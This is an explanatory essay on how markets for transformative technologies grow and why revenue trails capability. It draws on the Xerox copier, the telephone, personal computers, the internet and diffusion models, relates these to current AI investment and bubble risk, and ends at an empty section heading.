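# How fast markets for transformative technologies grow, why revenue lags capability, and what the lag means for bubble risk

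## What does it mean for revenue to lag capability?

Transformative technologies such as the railway, electric power and the internet usually work for years before they earn much money. Engineers can demonstrate the technology, and a few enthusiasts may own it, while the companies that sell it still take in very little. The delay matters to investors because they pay for track, cable or factories at the start and collect at the end, if at all. It matters now because AI investment is running far ahead of AI revenue, as Goswami (2026) writes in *The AI Investment Cycle* for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre.

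Capability is what a technology can do in a test or demonstration, whether or not anyone pays for it. Revenue is what its sellers take in. Several stages lie between the two, and the office photocopier went through all of them.

### From a working invention to a share price

Chester Carlson invented xerography, a dry method of copying a page, in 1938. The Xerox 914, the first automatic plain-paper copier to use it, went on sale in 1959, according to EBSCO's reference entry. Inventors spent much of those 21 years experimenting, so the capability was still growing.

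Even the finished copier looked unsaleable. According to *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002), it cost about $2,000 to make, when a typical office copier sold for $300 and made 15 to 20 copies a day. Kodak, General Electric and IBM all declined to market it. IBM's consultants assumed that customers would have to buy the machine outright, and concluded that it had "no future in the office-copying-equipment market". Haloid, the small company that soon renamed itself Xerox, instead leased it for $95 a month, which included 2,000 copies, and charged 4 cents for each additional copy.

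Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population, in both adoption and intensity. Adoption is the share of households, workers or firms that use the technology at all, and intensity of use is how much each adopter uses it. An office that signed the lease became an adopter, but its bill depended on how much it copied. At 20 copies a day, it would make about 400 copies in a month of twenty working days and pay $95. Users actually averaged 2,000 copies a day, which comes to 40,000 a month and a bill of about $1,615, or 17 times as much. Americans had been making 20 million copies a year, and by 1966, EBSCO reports, they were making 14 billion.

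Xerox's revenue rose from $30 million to $2.5 billion by 1972. Profit is a further stage, because it depends on costs and on value capture, the share of a technology's benefit that its sellers keep as revenue or profit. Xerox kept a large share while it had a monopoly on plain-paper copying. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom describe how the US Federal Trade Commission then made it license its patents. Kodak and IBM entered the top of the market and Japanese manufacturers entered the bottom, so Xerox lost its monopoly even though copying remained just as useful to offices.

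Investors come last in this sequence, but they often act early because share prices depend on expected profits. In the early 1970s, Xerox belonged to the "Nifty Fifty", a group of large American growth companies prized by investors. The finance professor Jeremy Siegel later found that every technology share in the group, including Xerox, trailed the S&P 500 in the following decades, according to InternetNews' *Lessons Of History*.

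Other products were delayed at other stages. The dishwasher was invented in 1889, reached the market in 1912 and hit peak sales 49 years later, according to *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999). *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) dates its long period of low sales from 1915 to 1944. A product takes off when its sales turn from slow to rapid growth. Personal computers took off in 1982, eight years after the first commercial models, and *Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis, 1997) puts the average wait for take-off at six years for the more recent products in its sample.

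*AI as Normal Technology* describes a similar sequence for AI. A large language model is a capability, and a code editor built on it is a product. Individuals who use the editor to make simple apps are early adopters. Adaptation comes later, when people change what they do because the tool exists. It requires complementary investment, which is the spending on training, redesign, software and reorganisation that a technology needs before it pays off. This spending tends to be largest for a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions.

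Some of what looks like slow diffusion may be missing capability. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in February 2026. Patel said that firms go to great trouble to hire people, and that an AI system that can read a company's entire message history in minutes ought to be easier to take on than a new employee. If firms still hire the person, he argued, perhaps the AI can't do the job. Amodei answered that even a coding tool that is very easy to set up has to pass legal, security and compliance checks at a large company, so start-ups adopt it many months sooner. Which of them is right probably varies by task. Better models end delays caused by missing skills, but procurement delays can continue through several rounds of model improvements.

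### Adopters, use and price

The stages that bring in money fit into one identity:

revenue = adopters × use per adopter × price per unit of use

Take an invented service with a million users, each of whom makes 100 requests a month at 10 cents a request. Monthly revenue is $10 million. A year later two million people use it. The newcomers are less keen, so average use has dropped to 80 requests, and a rival has driven the price down to 5 cents:

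2,000,000 × 80 × $0.05 = $8,000,000

Adoption has doubled, total requests are up 60%, and revenue is down by a fifth. If each request costs 4 cents to serve, revenue after serving costs has fallen from $6 million to $1.6 million. With a flat subscription, the price per unit of use is the fee divided by the use, so heavier use lowers it. If Xerox had charged $95 for unlimited copying, the additional copies would have earned it nothing extra.

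The adopters term usually follows an S-curve: a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off. The standard model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass devised, gives a simple reason for the shape. In any year, the chance that someone who has not yet bought the product will buy it is

p + qF

where F is the share of eventual buyers who already own it, p stands for people who buy without waiting for others, and q for the pull of other people's example. With the average values that Kohli and colleagues estimated for household products (p = 0.0076, q = 0.276), new buyers in a year amount to about 0.8% of the eventual market at the start. They reach 7% when half the market has bought, and drop below 3% once nine in ten have, because few people are left to persuade. The trouble is that the model fits the past much better than it predicts. Kohli and colleagues call it fairly unreliable as a forecast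 until several years of sales data exist, and by then investors have usually had to commit their money.

Even a correct forecast of how many people adopt a technology would not show how much they will use it, what they will pay, or what serving them will cost. In the Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* (2025), Andy Wu of Harvard Business School said that every question to ChatGPT costs its maker, OpenAI, money, so growth alone does not fix the economics. Amodei was more optimistic two months later. He told Patel that margins on serving AI models were already "very positive", and explained the losses with a hypothetical example in round numbers. A model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion, for a profit of $2 billion. But the company reports a large loss because it is also spending $10 billion to train the next model.

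Fast growth also makes it easy to misread a revenue figure. Recognised revenue is the sales a company has booked for a past period. Run-rate revenue is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year. A company whose monthly sales climb evenly from $100 million in January to $200 million in December has recognised revenue of $1.8 billion for the year and a December run rate of $2.4 billion. Both figures are accurate, but the company made only $1.8 billion in sales that year.

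### Paying first and earning later

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as track, cable, data centres and chips. Much AI capex comes from the hyperscalers, the largest owners of cloud data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. An asset's useful life is the number of years its owner expects it to earn money. Equipment that costs $10 billion and lasts five years has to bring in $2 billion a year after running costs to return the outlay, and each year without customers uses up a fifth of its life. Optical fibre lasts much longer. American telecom companies left most of their new fibre unused at the height of the dot-com boom, but it carried traffic for decades afterwards. Goswami notes, however, that two of the builders, WorldCom and Global Crossing, went bankrupt.

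Investors also count later money for less, because they could earn a return elsewhere while they wait. If they want 10% a year, $100 due in five years is worth 100 ÷ 1.10⁵, or about $62, today. A discounted cash flow valuation does this for every future year and adds up the results:

value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here C₁ is the cash the investor expects next year, C₂ the cash expected the year after, and r the return the investor requires. Fundamental value is what an asset is worth given the cash it can reasonably be expected to produce, judged by what people could have known at the time. Nobody can observe it directly. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gives the example of a house, whose value depends on rents 20, 50 or 100 years away, but still defends the concept as a guide for policy. Fundamental value is even harder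 to estimate for a young technology, because most of the cash is expected far in the future and there is little record to extrapolate from.

### Three claims in one word

In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the AI market was in a bubble. That October Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called it "a kind of industrial bubble, as opposed to financial bubbles" (both reported in Fortune, 2025). Both men expected good to come of it. The word "bubble" has at least three meanings, and not all of them imply a bad outcome.

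Most economists use "bubble" to mean a period in which prices are well above fundamental value. Baumann and Janischewski (2025), in *What are Asset Price Bubbles?*, reviewed 122 papers on the subject. Of the 110 that defined the term, 92 tied it to fundamental value, and only 11 made a crash part of the definition.

People can also mean overbuilding, where companies have built more capacity than customers will pay to use. This claim needs a date, because demand can catch up. The fibre laid during the dot-com boom far exceeded what was needed in 2000, but demand absorbed it within about a decade. Goswami points out that AI companies can have too few chips for today's work while building more capacity than today's revenue justifies.

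Or they mean only that prices rose a long way and then fell. The historian Charles Kindleberger defined bubbles roughly this way, as rapid and unsustainable rises that implode. But big rises often don't implode. *Why Bubbles Occur* cites a 2019 study by Greenwood and colleagues, who searched American industry data from 1928 to 2012 for cases where share prices had more than doubled within two years and found 40. In 21 cases, prices fell by at least 40% within the next two years. In the other 19, prices kept climbing, by 46% on average over two years.

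A crash also doesn't show that buyers were foolish. Suppose a company has one chance in four of being worth $400 a share and three chances in four of being worth nothing. A fair price is $100 a share. Buyers at that price lose everything three times out of four, even though they didn't overpay. Baumann and Janischewski mention another way shares can fall without buyers having been foolish, in which an innovator's shares stay high until competitors copy its product. Something like that happened to Xerox. Its shareholders' poor returns alone can't show whether they paid too much in 1972 or paid a sensible price before a patent ruling and Japanese competition hurt the company.

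Wu uses "bubble" in yet another sense in the Harvard Gazette. He would call it a bubble when there is a significant mismatch between the value people imagine a technology creating and the value anyone is capturing now. This describes the lag very well, but as a definition of a bubble it covers almost every promising young technology. And because the definition already includes the lag, it can't be used to ask whether the lag *causes* bubbles.

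### From the lag to a fall in values

The worry about slow revenue comes down to an argument in four steps:

1. Revenue arrives years after capability.
2. Investors set prices, and companies build, as though it will arrive sooner.
3. Owners and lenders cannot wait, because debts fall due, equipment ages and fresh money dries up.
4. Values therefore fall, even if the technology succeeds.

Amodei described the problem bluntly to Patel. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and stood at an annual rate of roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so the company has to choose its computing capacity for 2027 before it knows its revenue for that year. If revenue kept growing tenfold, it would reach an annual rate of $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei said that if he bought computing on that scale and revenue reached only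 $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy (also reported in Fortune, 2026), even though a product with $800 billion of sales is not a failed technology. The company would also go bankrupt if revenue grew only fivefold a year, or if the expected growth came a year late.

He told the story to explain why Anthropic had ordered less than that, which points to the weakest part of the argument, because a lag doesn't harm anyone who has allowed for it. Investors who expect to wait ten years can pay less and borrow for longer, so slow revenue is dangerous only where people have misjudged how slow it will be or left no margin for error.

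Owners also differ in how long they can wait. Wu expects the large cloud companies to get through a slowdown without distress because they have plenty of customers outside AI. He sees more danger for the companies that build the models and for "neoclouds", firms that rent out AI chips, many of which rely on borrowed money. How long owners can wait also depends partly on investors' confidence. Wu told the Harvard Gazette that "the vision eventually becomes the reality" if investors keep faith long enough for costs to fall and for companies to work out how to charge.

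## How long did the telephone, the personal computer and the internet take to become large markets?

The telephone had reached half of American households by 1946, 69 years after it first went into commercial use. The personal computer reached half of households about 25 years after the first kits went on sale, and the internet did so about nine years after it opened to business. Revenue did not always rise with adoption. The Bell company was making good money when hardly anyone had a telephone, while online advertising revenue fell by a quarter in the two years after 2000, when millions of people were coming online.

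### The telephone

Alexander Graham Bell applied for his telephone patent in February 1876 and sent speech down a wire the following month. Few people saw a business in the invention. According to *Communications*, by the economic historian Alexander Field, Bell's backers offered the rights to the telegraph company Western Union for $100,000 that autumn. Its chief executive turned them down, asking what use the company could make of "an electrical toy". The first commercial use came in May 1877, at a burglar-alarm business in Boston. Two years later, the New York telephone directory listed 252 names on a single card.

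Western Union soon changed its mind. It set up a rival telephone company with Thomas Edison on the technical staff, fought Bell in court for a year and concluded that it would lose. Under the 1879 settlement, as *Telephomania* (2014) describes it, Western Union kept to telegraphs and left telephones to Bell's investors, who also bought Western Union's telephone systems in 55 cities. By 1882, about five years after the telephone's first commercial use, American Bell had gross earnings of over $1 million a year and its shares had passed $1,000. Bell did not need a mass market because its patent monopoly let it charge high prices to the few customers who most wanted a telephone.

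Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Three years later the United States had about 500,000 telephones, or at most one for every 30 households, and four-fifths of them were on Bell lines. The expiry of the patents let anyone make or buy telephone equipment and start a local system. Sterling, Bernt and Weiss date the competition that followed from the expiry until about 1921. Many of the independent companies began in rural districts that Bell had not served. Telephone use also grew quickly in the cities. According to Field, New York had 56,000 telephone users in 1900 and 810,000 in 1908. By 1914 the country had one telephone for every ten people.

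People already disagreed at the time about how much of this growth came from competition. AT&T, by then the parent of the Bell companies, published a chart in its 1909 annual report comparing cities where it had rivals with similar cities where it had none. The chart tracked the fall in Bell's revenue per telephone since 1894 and the rise in telephones per hundred people, and AT&T concluded that competition had "no effect on Bell revenue". *early U.S. telephone competition*, an essay about the chart, disagrees and credits competition with making the United States the world leader in telephones. AT&T's comparison may also understate the effect of competition, because the threat of a new rival could have held prices down even in cities where Bell was still alone. Whatever the cause, Bell's revenue per telephone fell as telephones spread, so its total revenue grew more slowly than its number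 of telephones.

Competition also split the network. Bell refused to connect the independents to its long-distance lines, and gave way only in 1913, under government pressure and with conditions. In cities with two unconnected systems, AT&T complained, people had to pay for two subscriptions to reach everyone. This matters because a telephone is worth little until other people have one. Among n subscribers, the number of pairs who can talk to each other is

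n(n − 1) ÷ 2

The 252 names on New York's card make 31,626 possible pairs. Ten times as many subscribers would make about 3.2 million, roughly a hundred times as many pairs. Most of those pairs will never want to talk, so the network's value doesn't rise a hundredfold, but each new subscriber makes the service a little more useful to everyone who already has it. If two unconnected companies split the 2,520 subscribers equally, half of the pairs can't call each other.

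The same arithmetic made telephones expensive to connect. Field points out that linking ten subscribers directly to one another takes 45 lines, while a central exchange needs only ten. But exchanges were expensive too. The early switchboards could not handle more than 500 to 1,000 subscribers, and the larger boards that replaced them could cost over a third of a million dollars. Telegraph companies had used a single steel wire, but a clear telephone line needed two wires, preferably of copper, which cost four times as much. Calls also faded beyond about 30 miles until engineers began fitting loading coils, which reduce signal loss, in the 1900s. In its chart *US Household Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025*, *The Geography of Transport Systems* also attributes the telephone's slow spread to its wiring, and contrasts it with radio, which arrived later, needed no wires and spread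 rapidly.

During the Depression, households gave up telephone lines they already had, which wiring can't explain. According to the Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media*, the share of households with a telephone fell by a quarter, from 41.6% in 1929 to 31.3% in 1933. It did not return to its 1929 level until 1942. Meanwhile, the share with a radio rose from 39% in 1930 to 73% in 1940. The most likely reason for the difference is that a family bought a radio once and advertisers paid for the programmes, whereas the telephone company sent a bill every month. Subscriptions give a seller steady income in good years, but customers can cancel when money is short.

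The telephone became ordinary in American homes only after the Second World War. The share of households with one passed half in 1946, three-quarters in 1957 and 90% in 1970. In 1960, about one home in five nationwide had no telephone, but in Mississippi 55% had none, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables*.

### The personal computer

Hobbyists could buy a personal computer as a kit from 1975. Apple, Commodore and Radio Shack brought out ready-made machines in 1977, and IBM followed with its PC in 1981. In 1984, when the Census Bureau first asked about computers, 8.2% of households had one. That share rose to 15.0% in 1989, 22.8% in 1993, 36.6% in 1997 and 51.0% in August 2000 (Day, Janus and Davis, *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*, 2005).

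The 2000 survey was the first to find computers in more than half of American homes, according to a New York Times report quoted by Chavan (2001) in *Census Bureau*. Popular tables often say that computers reached half of households in 1996, which can't be right if little more than a third had one in 1997. Using the 1996 date would understate the lag, which was about 25 years, by four years.

Household figures also miss much of the computer market. *When the Internet reached half of US households*, a hobbyist's history and only a rough guide, puts worldwide sales of the IBM PC and its imitators at 60 million in the 1980s. Only about 14 million American homes had a computer of any kind in 1989. Offices, buyers abroad and people on their second or third machine account for most of the difference. Even at $1,000 each, 60 million computers would have brought in $60 billion over the decade, so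 manufacturers were probably taking in several billion dollars a year while five in six American homes still had no computer. They received the full price at the time of sale, and many of their customers were businesses that could afford it.

The home-computer business was risky even for companies with large sales. In the early 1980s the makers of cheap home computers fought a price war. Texas Instruments cut the price of its TI-99/4A from $525 to about $100 in two years and left the business in October 1983. Warner Communications sold Atari's home-computer business in 1984, and Coleco dropped its Adam computer in 1985. Commodore sold millions of machines, but buyers gradually settled on computers that could run the same software as IBM's. The share of American households with a computer nearly doubled between 1984 and 1989. An investor who foresaw that growth could still have backed a company,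 such as Texas Instruments, that left the market before it happened.

Prices kept falling as the market grew. The average personal computer cost $1,450 in 1997 and about $950 in 2001, according to industry figures that the Associated Press (2001) reported. At the lower price, manufacturers had to sell 53% more machines to earn the same revenue. The share of households with a computer rose by about that much, from 36.6% to 56.3%, but revenue depended on annual sales, and a household that already had a working computer might not buy another for some time.

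Price also helps explain who had not yet bought a computer. *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States* (Newburger, 2001) reports that in 2000, 88% of families with incomes of $75,000 or more had a computer, compared with 28% of families with incomes below $25,000. In 2003, 95% of families earning $100,000 or more had one, while Day and colleagues put the figure for all households at 62%. By then, most of the remaining customers had less money to spend, so manufacturers could not expect new buyers to pay as much as the early ones had.

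### The internet

Engineers linked the first computers on ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, in 1969. Field notes that the network was closed to openly commercial business until 1992, so for more than twenty years almost nobody could make money from it directly. Households then took it up quickly. Day and colleagues report that 18.0% were online in 1997, 41.5% in August 2000 and 50.4% in September 2001.

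The internet could spread so fast partly because it built on 25 years of computer sales and a century of telephone wiring. A household that already had a computer and a telephone line only had to sign up with a provider. In 1997 fewer than half of homes with a computer had someone using the internet there, and by 2000 more than four in five did. Growth slowed once most computer owners were online, and by October 2003 only 54.7% of households had internet access. When the Census Bureau asked the rest for their main reason for not having it, 39% said they did not need it or were not interested, 23% said it cost too much, and 23% had no computer or an inadequate one.

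Estimates of when the internet reached half of households differ by source. The research firm Nielsen announced in August 2000 that half of households had internet access. The Census Bureau's survey the same month found 41.5%, counting only homes where at least one person used the internet. At the rate households were then joining, the gap between the two figures equals about a year of growth.

Online advertising at first grew even faster than the audience. ClickZ's *The Internet Ad Year in Review* gives revenue of $267 million in 1996 and nearly $2 billion in 1998. By then, online advertising had overtaken outdoor advertising, according to InternetNews. Quarterly figures from the industry's trade body, the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB, 2015), add up to $8.1 billion for 2000. Revenue then fell to $7.1 billion in 2001 and $6.0 billion in 2002.

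The audience was still growing. *Computer and Internet Use*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, counted over 26 million more people online in September 2001 than 13 months earlier. Between 2000 and 2003, the number of connected households rose 42%, from 43.6 million to 62 million, while annual advertising revenue fell from $8.1 billion to $7.3 billion. Advertising revenue per connected household therefore fell 37%, from about $185 to $117.

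Some of this was due to the weak economy, and the IAB pointed out that spending on offline advertising was falling too. But the industry was also unprepared to sell its advertising space. In IAB's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026), Rich LeFurgy, the IAB's first chief executive, recalls that every company had its own formats, rules and contracts. Amanda Richman, who worked on Coca-Cola's digital advertising in the late 1990s, says in the same report that the company's entire annual digital advertising budget was $1 million, and that big advertisers began to move money out of television in a disciplined way only in the mid-2000s. These are memories from decades later, but they fit the figures. Internet advertising revenue passed its 2000 level in 2004, $25 billion in 2010 and $100 billion in 2018, and reached $294.6 billion in 2025.

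Very little of that rise can have come from new households. Advertising revenue in 2025 was about 40 times its 2003 level, but the number of connected households can at most have slightly more than doubled, even if every American home is now online. Revenue per connected household must therefore have grown more than fifteenfold, without adjusting for inflation. People spent more time on the internet and began using it on their phones, and advertisers moved their budgets online.

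Shopping moved online even more slowly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026) begins in the last quarter of 1999, when online sales were 0.6% of American retail sales. In the autumn of 2001, when half of American households were online, the share was 1.1%. From there it took about ten years to reach 5%, at the end of 2011, and more than seventeen to reach 10%, at the start of 2019.

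Online shopping was already fairly common among internet users in 2000, but they bought very little of what they needed that way. The Associated Press reported that 40% of adults who used the internet that year shopped or paid bills there. The retail total also includes cars and petrol, which people seldom buy online, so the online share could not have risen very close to 100%.

The pandemic pushed online shopping from 11.9% of retail sales to 16.3% in one quarter of 2020. Some of that increase was growth that would otherwise have come in later years. Shoppers went back to stores, the share fell to 14.2% in 2022, and it did not pass its 2020 peak until the third quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, online sales were $340.2 billion, or 17.1% of retail sales, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026).

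How long internet companies waited for revenue depended on what they sold. Access providers could bill a household as soon as it signed up, while websites had to wait for advertisers and shoppers to change their habits. If each of the 43.6 million households online in 2000 had paid $20 a month, a common price for a dial-up connection, access providers would have taken in about $10.5 billion a year, more than all online advertising earned in 2000.

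### When the clock starts

The table measures time from the first commercial sale or, for the internet, from its opening to commercial use. The 10% date for the computer is estimated from the surveys on either side of it. The 10% date for the telephone can only be given as a range, because yearly household figures begin in 1920, when 35% of households already had one.

| | Start | 10% of US households | 50% | 90% | Revenue |
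|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1877 | Between 1897 and 1920 | 1946 | 1970 | Over $1 million a year by 1882 (American Bell) |
| Personal computer | 1975 | About 1985 | 2000 | After 2003 | Over $1 billion a year in the 1980s (estimate from unit sales) |
| Internet | 1992 | Before 1997 | 2001 | After 2003 | Online advertising: over $1 billion in 1998, over $100 billion in 2018. Online shopping: 10% of retail sales in 2019 |

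The revenue amounts are not directly comparable, because a dollar bought far more in 1882 than in 1998. The time each technology took to reach half of households also depends on the starting year chosen. The internet took nine years from 1992, 12 from the proposal for the World Wide Web in 1989, and 32 from ARPANET. The personal computer took 25 years from the first kits or 19 from the IBM PC, and Golder and Tellis date the first commercial models to 1974 rather than the usual 1975. The telephone took 69 years from its first commercial use or 52 from the end of Bell's patents.

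These choices can reverse the ranking. The internet spread almost three times as fast as the personal computer if it is dated from its opening to business, but more slowly if it is dated from the start of ARPANET in 1969. A writer can make technology seem to be speeding up by dating the telephone from its patent and the internet from the first popular web browsers, or suggest the opposite by dating the internet from ARPANET.

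One way to avoid choosing a start date is to compare how long each technology took to go from 35% of households to half. The telephone took 26 years, the personal computer about three, and the internet slightly under two. The Depression explains much of the telephone's delay, but even without the 13 years it took to regain its 1929 level, the telephone would have needed another 13. This measure leaves out the early years, when a company may have spent its money and found few customers.

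Investors measure the wait from when they put their money in. Someone who backed Bell in 1877 waited about five years for substantial revenue and would have waited 69 years for half of households to have a telephone. By 2000, an investor in a website could already reach more than 40% of American homes, but online advertising then fell and did not pass its 2000 level until 2004.

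## What holds across many technologies, and is adoption getting faster?

New products tend to sell slowly for years and then take off suddenly, but the wait varies too much for an average to be a safe forecast. In a comparison of 30 American markets, the wait was two years for the compact disc player and 37 for the electric blanket. Adoption sped up during the twentieth century, but much of the speedup probably came from richer households and networks already in place, so investors can't assume that adoption will keep getting faster.

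### Why early sales reveal so little

In the Bass model, a remaining non-user's chance of adopting in a given year is p + qF, with p for outside influence such as advertising, q for imitation and F for the share who have already adopted. Multiplying it by the share still without the product gives the rate of new adoption:

(p + qF) × (1 − F)

Solving for the share who have adopted after t years gives

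F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p + q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p + q)t))

If q is larger than p, new adoption peaks after

ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q) years

With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, new adoptions peak after about 6.2 years, and 15% of eventual adopters have the product by year 3. Cutting p to 0.003 delays the peak to 12.6 years and lowers the year 3 share to below 2%. Real products differ this much, with average values of p ranging from 0.0007 to 0.03 in *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, an online guide to marketing research.

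| p (q = 0.38 throughout) | Adopted by year 3 | Adopted by year 10 | Peak of new adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 15% | 81% | 6.2 years |
| 0.003 | 1.7% | 26% | 12.6 years |
| 0.0007 | 0.4% | 7% | 16.5 years |

People copy one another equally readily in all three rows. The wait grows only because fewer people buy without an example to follow.

Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), and it gave good predictions of the size and date of their sales peaks. But those were historical data. An investor has to infer p, q and the size of the market from the first few years of sales. Suppose m people will eventually buy and N have bought so far. While N is small, the number of new buyers in a year is roughly

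mp + qN

Early sales depend on market size only through the product mp, so a small market of eager buyers at first looks much like a large market of hesitant ones. If one market has 10 million eventual buyers and p = 0.01, another has 100 million and p = 0.001, and both have q = 0.4, then after three years 558,000 people have bought in the first and 578,000 in the second. Ordinary noise in sales figures could hide that difference. Yet the first market peaks in year 9 at about a million new buyers a year, while the second peaks in year 15 at about ten million.

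Statistical software doesn't solve the problem. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations and to simulated sales. The estimated market size was often close to the number of people who had already bought. In realistic conditions, the usual method could underestimate the market by 20% and overestimate imitation by 30%, even when the simulated buyers followed the Bass model exactly. A forecaster who makes both errors will expect the market to be smaller and fill up faster than it does.

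*The Bass Model* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, 2007) recommends estimating market size separately, for example by surveying people about their long-term plans to buy. Before launch, a company can also use p and q from a similar product. But most published values come from products that succeeded, so using them assumes the new product will succeed too. The basic model also leaves out replacement purchases.

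### The years before take-off

Published values of p and q can also leave out the slowest years. Golder and Tellis point out in *Will It Ever Fly?* that diffusion researchers often use sales data only from take-off onwards. They studied the period before take-off for 31 consumer durables. They dated take-off to the first year in which a product's sales growth crossed a threshold, with a higher threshold for products with very small sales, because a few thousand extra units can triple those sales without starting a mass market.

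Sales jumped by more than 400% on average at take-off. The 16 products launched after the Second World War took off, on average, when only 1.7% of households owned them and their price had dropped to 63% of the launch price. Many products took off at prices near $1,000, $500 or $100. The managers whom Golder and Tellis interviewed tended to forecast straight-line growth, and many did not know that successful products usually had a distinct take-off. The researchers' model, which relied mainly on price and market penetration, could predict at launch when a product would take off with an expected average error of 1.9 years, which is much better than guessing but still large when the average wait is six years.

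Golder and Tellis emphasised falling prices. Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, argued that the entry of new firms mattered more. Across 30 consumer and industrial innovations, entry explained the timing of take-off better than price or anything else they tested. They reasoned that the first commercial versions of a product are primitive, and newcomers improve them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?* adds that more competitors can also mean more shops, more advertising and better infrastructure, such as roads and petrol stations for cars. In some markets, including turbojet engines, sales rose even as prices went up.

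Agarwal told the magazine that price was "unimportant" in causing take-off, which is probably too strong. Five years later, she, Bayus and Wooseong Kang published a study which found that new competitors pushed prices down, while rapidly falling prices discouraged other firms from entering. In the personal computer market, prices fell by about 20% a year between 1974 and 1982, and the number of manufacturers climbed as high as 93. Sales then nearly quadrupled in 1982. Price cuts, better machines or both could explain that. Entry may also be partly a symptom of improving products, since firms have good reason to enter when they see that a product will soon be good enough for a mass market.

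*Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) reports that the innovations Agarwal and Bayus studied took an average of 30 years to go from invention to first sale and another 14 to take off. The time from first sale to takeoff varied widely. Of the 30 markets for which Bayus and colleagues list dates, just over half took off within ten years of the first sale, but eight took more than twenty. An investor who planned for the average wait would have run out of time in many of these markets, though all of them eventually took off.

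Bento and Wilson measured a similar early period, from first experiments to the start of mass commercialisation, for 16 energy technologies. It averaged 22 years. Technologies that could readily replace an existing one got through it faster, but neither initial cost nor the size of the equipment explained the differences in length.

### Whether adoption pays

Bass explained the S-curve by imitation, but an economist had already offered a different explanation. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, asked why farmers in some parts of the United States took up hybrid seed corn much earlier and faster than farmers elsewhere. He fitted a logistic curve, a standard S-curve, to the share of corn land planted with hybrids in each state and in smaller districts:

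share planted = K ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

K is the ceiling, the share at which use levels off, and b is the slope, which sets the speed. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4 ÷ b years, so doubling b halves the time. The constant a shifts the curve earlier or later. Griliches set each area's start date as the year when hybrids reached 10% of its corn land (Stokey 2018, *Technology Diffusion*).

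He then looked for the causes of each difference. Breeders had to develop hybrids suited to each area, and seed companies had to start selling there. Griliches attributed late starts to the lower profits seed companies could expect from entering some areas. Once farmers could buy the seed, the gain from switching helped explain both how fast they adopted it and how much land they eventually planted with it. In the subtitle of *Hybrid corn and the economics of innovation* (1960), he concluded that differences in the profitability of hybrid corn explained the geographic differences in its use.

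In this account, a farmer who waits may simply have less to gain. The shape of the adoption curve can't show why people waited. Suppose the price of a machine falls steadily, and most firms would gain a middling amount from it while a few would gain a lot or very little. The number of firms for which it pays will rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even if no firm copies another. The reason for waiting matters because early sales help to bring later ones if people are waiting for an example, but people for whom the product doesn't yet pay will wait until it becomes cheaper or better.

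Griliches's logistic curve has a weakness too. With a fixed slope and ceiling, it assumes that the gain from adopting stays about the same, which is a poor assumption for a technology that keeps improving. Griliches later wrote that he was not entirely happy with a formula in which time itself drove adoption. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried a model in which the rate of adoption depended directly on profitability.

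### Arriving in a country and being used there

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries started using a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Most people in a country may still have to wait decades after that.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated the date of arrival from the intensity of use. They covered 25 technologies in 139 countries. Leaving out their adjustments for income and wages, the curve they fitted to each country has the form

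log of use = a + bt + c × ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ the year of invention and D the number of years before the technology reached the country. A longer delay moves the curve to the right, and a smaller value of a moves it down, meaning less use at every stage, including the long run. The last term rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a curve that is still bending sharply indicates that the technology arrived recently. The researchers can therefore estimate an arrival date even when a country's records begin later.

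The average lag was 42 years, and countries outside the West used the technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones. Over two centuries the gap in arrival dates narrowed while the gap in intensity widened. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these patterns can account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820. Late arrival accounted for much of that growth in the nineteenth century, and low intensity for much of it in the twentieth.

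Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies no longer follow a logistic path once the measure of diffusion includes how much each adopter uses them. A company that charges by use, as Xerox did with its copiers, can keep growing after the number of adopters levels off. Two countries can also have the same number of adopters even though one buys half as much of the technology.

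### Is adoption speeding up?

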